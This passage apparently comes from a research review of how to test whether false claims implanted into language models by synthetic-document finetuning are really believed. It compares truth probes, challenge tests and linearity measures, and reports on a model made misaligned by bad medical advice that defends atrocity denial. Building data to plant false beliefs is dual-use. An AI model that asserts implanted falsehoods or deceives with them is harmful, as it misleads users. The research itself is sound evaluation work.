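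This doesn't necessarily contradict the success that Slocum and colleagues had with downstream tasks. A model writing oven code has to choose a temperature, so an implanted temperature has an obvious use. A change in sentiment about factory farming may not affect a task so directly. But the finding does mean we can't assume that a new implant will affect what a model does just because the model answers direct questions well, or even because SDF has worked with other claims.

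### Agreement about individual claims

In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) ran the closest test of whether a probe and behaviour agree on each claim. They trained Llama 3.3 70B to play 15 historical characters, including Charles Darwin, using 300 in-character answers for each. For each character, they wrote 120 false statements that the character would have believed, such as that a luminiferous aether transmits light.

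They then presented each statement as the model's own earlier reply and responded, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." The model defended statements more often when a truth probe scored them higher. The defence rate was about 7% for statements one standard deviation below the average probe score and 27% for those one standard deviation above. The correlation within each character averaged 0.21 and was positive for 14 of the 15 characters.

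The probe and the challenge might correlate only because more plausible statements both score higher on the probe and are easier to defend. To check this, Sturgeon and colleagues replaced each statement's probe score with how much training had changed that score. The correlation fell from 0.21 to 0.15. The two tests therefore seem to have something in common besides plausibility, though even a correlation of 0.21 accounts for only about 4% of the variation.

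Noise probably explains part of the weakness. The researchers challenged each statement only once, and the model either defended it or didn't. If the reliability of a test is the correlation between two independent runs of it, then

r_observed = r_true × √(reliability_A × reliability_B).

If both tests have a reliability of 0.5, a true correlation of 0.6 between them would appear as 0.3. Repeating each challenge several times would show how much of the disagreement is noise.

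Sturgeon and colleagues also compared different kinds of training. Open Character Training teaches a model a character from a short written constitution. Finetuning on bad medical advice can produce emergent misalignment, in which a model becomes malicious on unrelated subjects. The probe shift in the table is how far false statements moved on a scale where 0 is the average false statement and 1 is the average true one.

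| Training of Llama 3.3 70B | Probe shift | Claims defended | Claims used in later reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-character answers | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Bad medical advice | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The last two models defended false claims about equally often, but the probe shift was more than twice as large in the last one. The comparison is rough because the two models defended different claims, and the 0.28 covers only claims that deny atrocities or praise the people responsible for them.

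The model trained on bad medical advice also defended ordinary factual errors, such as the Atlantic being the largest ocean, although the probe shift for such errors was almost zero. Sturgeon and colleagues conclude that challenging this model measured its general rigidity. Within each category of claim, the probe shift did not predict which claims the model defended. Because of this discriminant problem, a study of implants should also challenge the model on unrelated claims.

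### Linear readability and later learning

*Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (Mehri and Schütze, 2026) reports the strongest link between an internal measure and later use. It distinguishes active facts, which a model can build on when it learns something new, from inert facts, which it can only recall.

To measure the difference, they started from relations that models had already learned, such as which continent a place is in. They gave each answer an arbitrary label, for example "crab" for Europe and "zebra" for Asia, and finetuned the model on the labels of some places. They then tested whether a model trained to label Paris "crab" would give Munich the same label, which it could do only by using what it had already learned about where Munich is.

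Before the finetuning, they trained a linear probe to read the original answer from the activation at the subject's last token. They measured how linearly readable each relation was by scoring the probe on subjects it had not seen. Across 70 relations, the correlation between this score and success on the new labels was between 0.87 and 0.92 in each of 11 models.

The correlation between readability and success was still 0.70 to 0.82 after controlling for four alternative explanations at once: how well the model could recall the original relation, how many answers the relation had, how many training subjects it had, and how often its subjects appear in pretraining text. Recall alone correlated with success at 0.63 to 0.74, and at 0.40 to 0.58 after controlling for readability.

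The models' mistakes support the same conclusion. When a finetuned model gave a wrong label, Mehri and Schütze translated it back into the original answer it stood for, so a wrong "zebra" for Munich became "Asia". The probe's three highest-ranked answers accounted for 21.5% of the errors, compared with 8.8% after shuffling the errors among subjects. The original model's three highest-ranked answers accounted for 11.5%, compared with 7.3% after shuffling.

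All these relations were natural, and the correlations compare whole relations instead of individual facts. The two measures may also agree partly because both extend labelled examples to new subjects, one by fitting a probe and the other by finetuning a network. A test based on a debate or a piece of oven code is less like probing, so its correlation with probe results could be much lower.

The method could still work on implants if a researcher implanted a whole relation, such as which invented trade guild each of 200 towns belongs to. The researcher could use the natural relations to measure how well new labels usually generalise at a given level of readability. If labels built on the guilds generalised much worse than labels built on equally readable natural relations, the implanted facts would be more inert than the natural ones.

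### A study of agreement

No published study appears to have run three or more of the internal tests on the same implants. Such a study would need more claims than researchers have usually implanted. Slocum and colleagues used 24 claims in most of their experiments, and with a sample that size, an observed correlation of 0.5 between two tests has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.12 to 0.75.

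The number of claims needed to detect a correlation r, with a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of success, is roughly

n = (2.80 / artanh r)² + 3 + k,

where k is the number of variables controlled for. To detect a correlation of 0.3 with nine control variables, n is 94.

One workable design would use 100 false claims, 25 from each plausibility category, and 100 true claims that the model did not already know. The researcher would divide them among five copies of an 8-billion-parameter model, giving each copy 20 false and 20 true claims, as in the adversarial-probe experiment. The researcher would then shuffle each copy's documents together and mix them with web text. About half of the claims in each category would get 10,000 documents and the rest 40,000, so that the amount of training varies independently of plausibility.

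Slocum and colleagues put the cost of 40,000 documents at about $80 with Claude Haiku 3.5 or $16 with GPT-4.1 Nano. At those prices, the whole set would be affordable, at about $10,000 or $2,000, not counting the training runs.

For a baseline, the study could use a pool of 200 natural facts and compare each implant with the 20 that match it best. The researcher would run six internal tests on every claim: a standard truth probe, an adversarial probe, causal tracing, dictionary feature overlap, a within-model similarity score, and steering. They would then convert each score to its distance from the natural baseline, in standard deviations of the natural facts' scores. Running each test on two separate sets of prompts would show how reliable it is.

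For the probes, *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) recommends scoring one frozen direction in every condition and reporting the results beside those from refitted probes. The choice of method can change the result a great deal. For Open Character Training, Sturgeon and colleagues measured how much higher the probe scored falsehoods the character believed than falsehoods it would have rejected. The gap was 0.20 with refitted probes and 0.04 with the original one. When they kept the original direction but recalibrated its scale on the trained model, the gap was 0.39.

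The behavioural tests would be downstream tasks and multi-turn debates, repeated several times per claim. Running the same kind of debate about natural facts and unrelated falsehoods would show how much each copy resists changing its answers in general.

The analysis would then have four steps.

1. Compute the correlation between every pair of tests across the false implants, controlling for plausibility category, the original model's probability for the claim, the number of documents, and the copy of the model. These make up the nine control variables.
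2. Correct the correlations for reliability, and report them both before and after the correction.
3. Compare them with correlations between different traits measured by the same method, such as the truth probe and a probe for likely text.
4. Predict the debate results from the control variables alone, then add each internal test and see whether the predictions improve for claims left out of the fitting.

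Six tests make 15 pairs, so the researcher should name one main pair in advance or use a stricter significance threshold. With a standard correction for 15 comparisons, 100 claims are enough to detect correlations of about 0.38.

The researcher could also implant the same false claims by prompting and by mechanistic editing, but should analyse each method separately. If SDF claims do better than edited ones on every test, pooling the methods will make the tests appear to agree, just as pooling plausible and implausible claims did in the invented example. *The Truth Was Never Gone* advises comparing methods of inducing deception only where the resulting behaviour matches. For implants, that would mean comparing prompting with SDF on a given claim only if the prompted model and the SDF model assert it about equally often.
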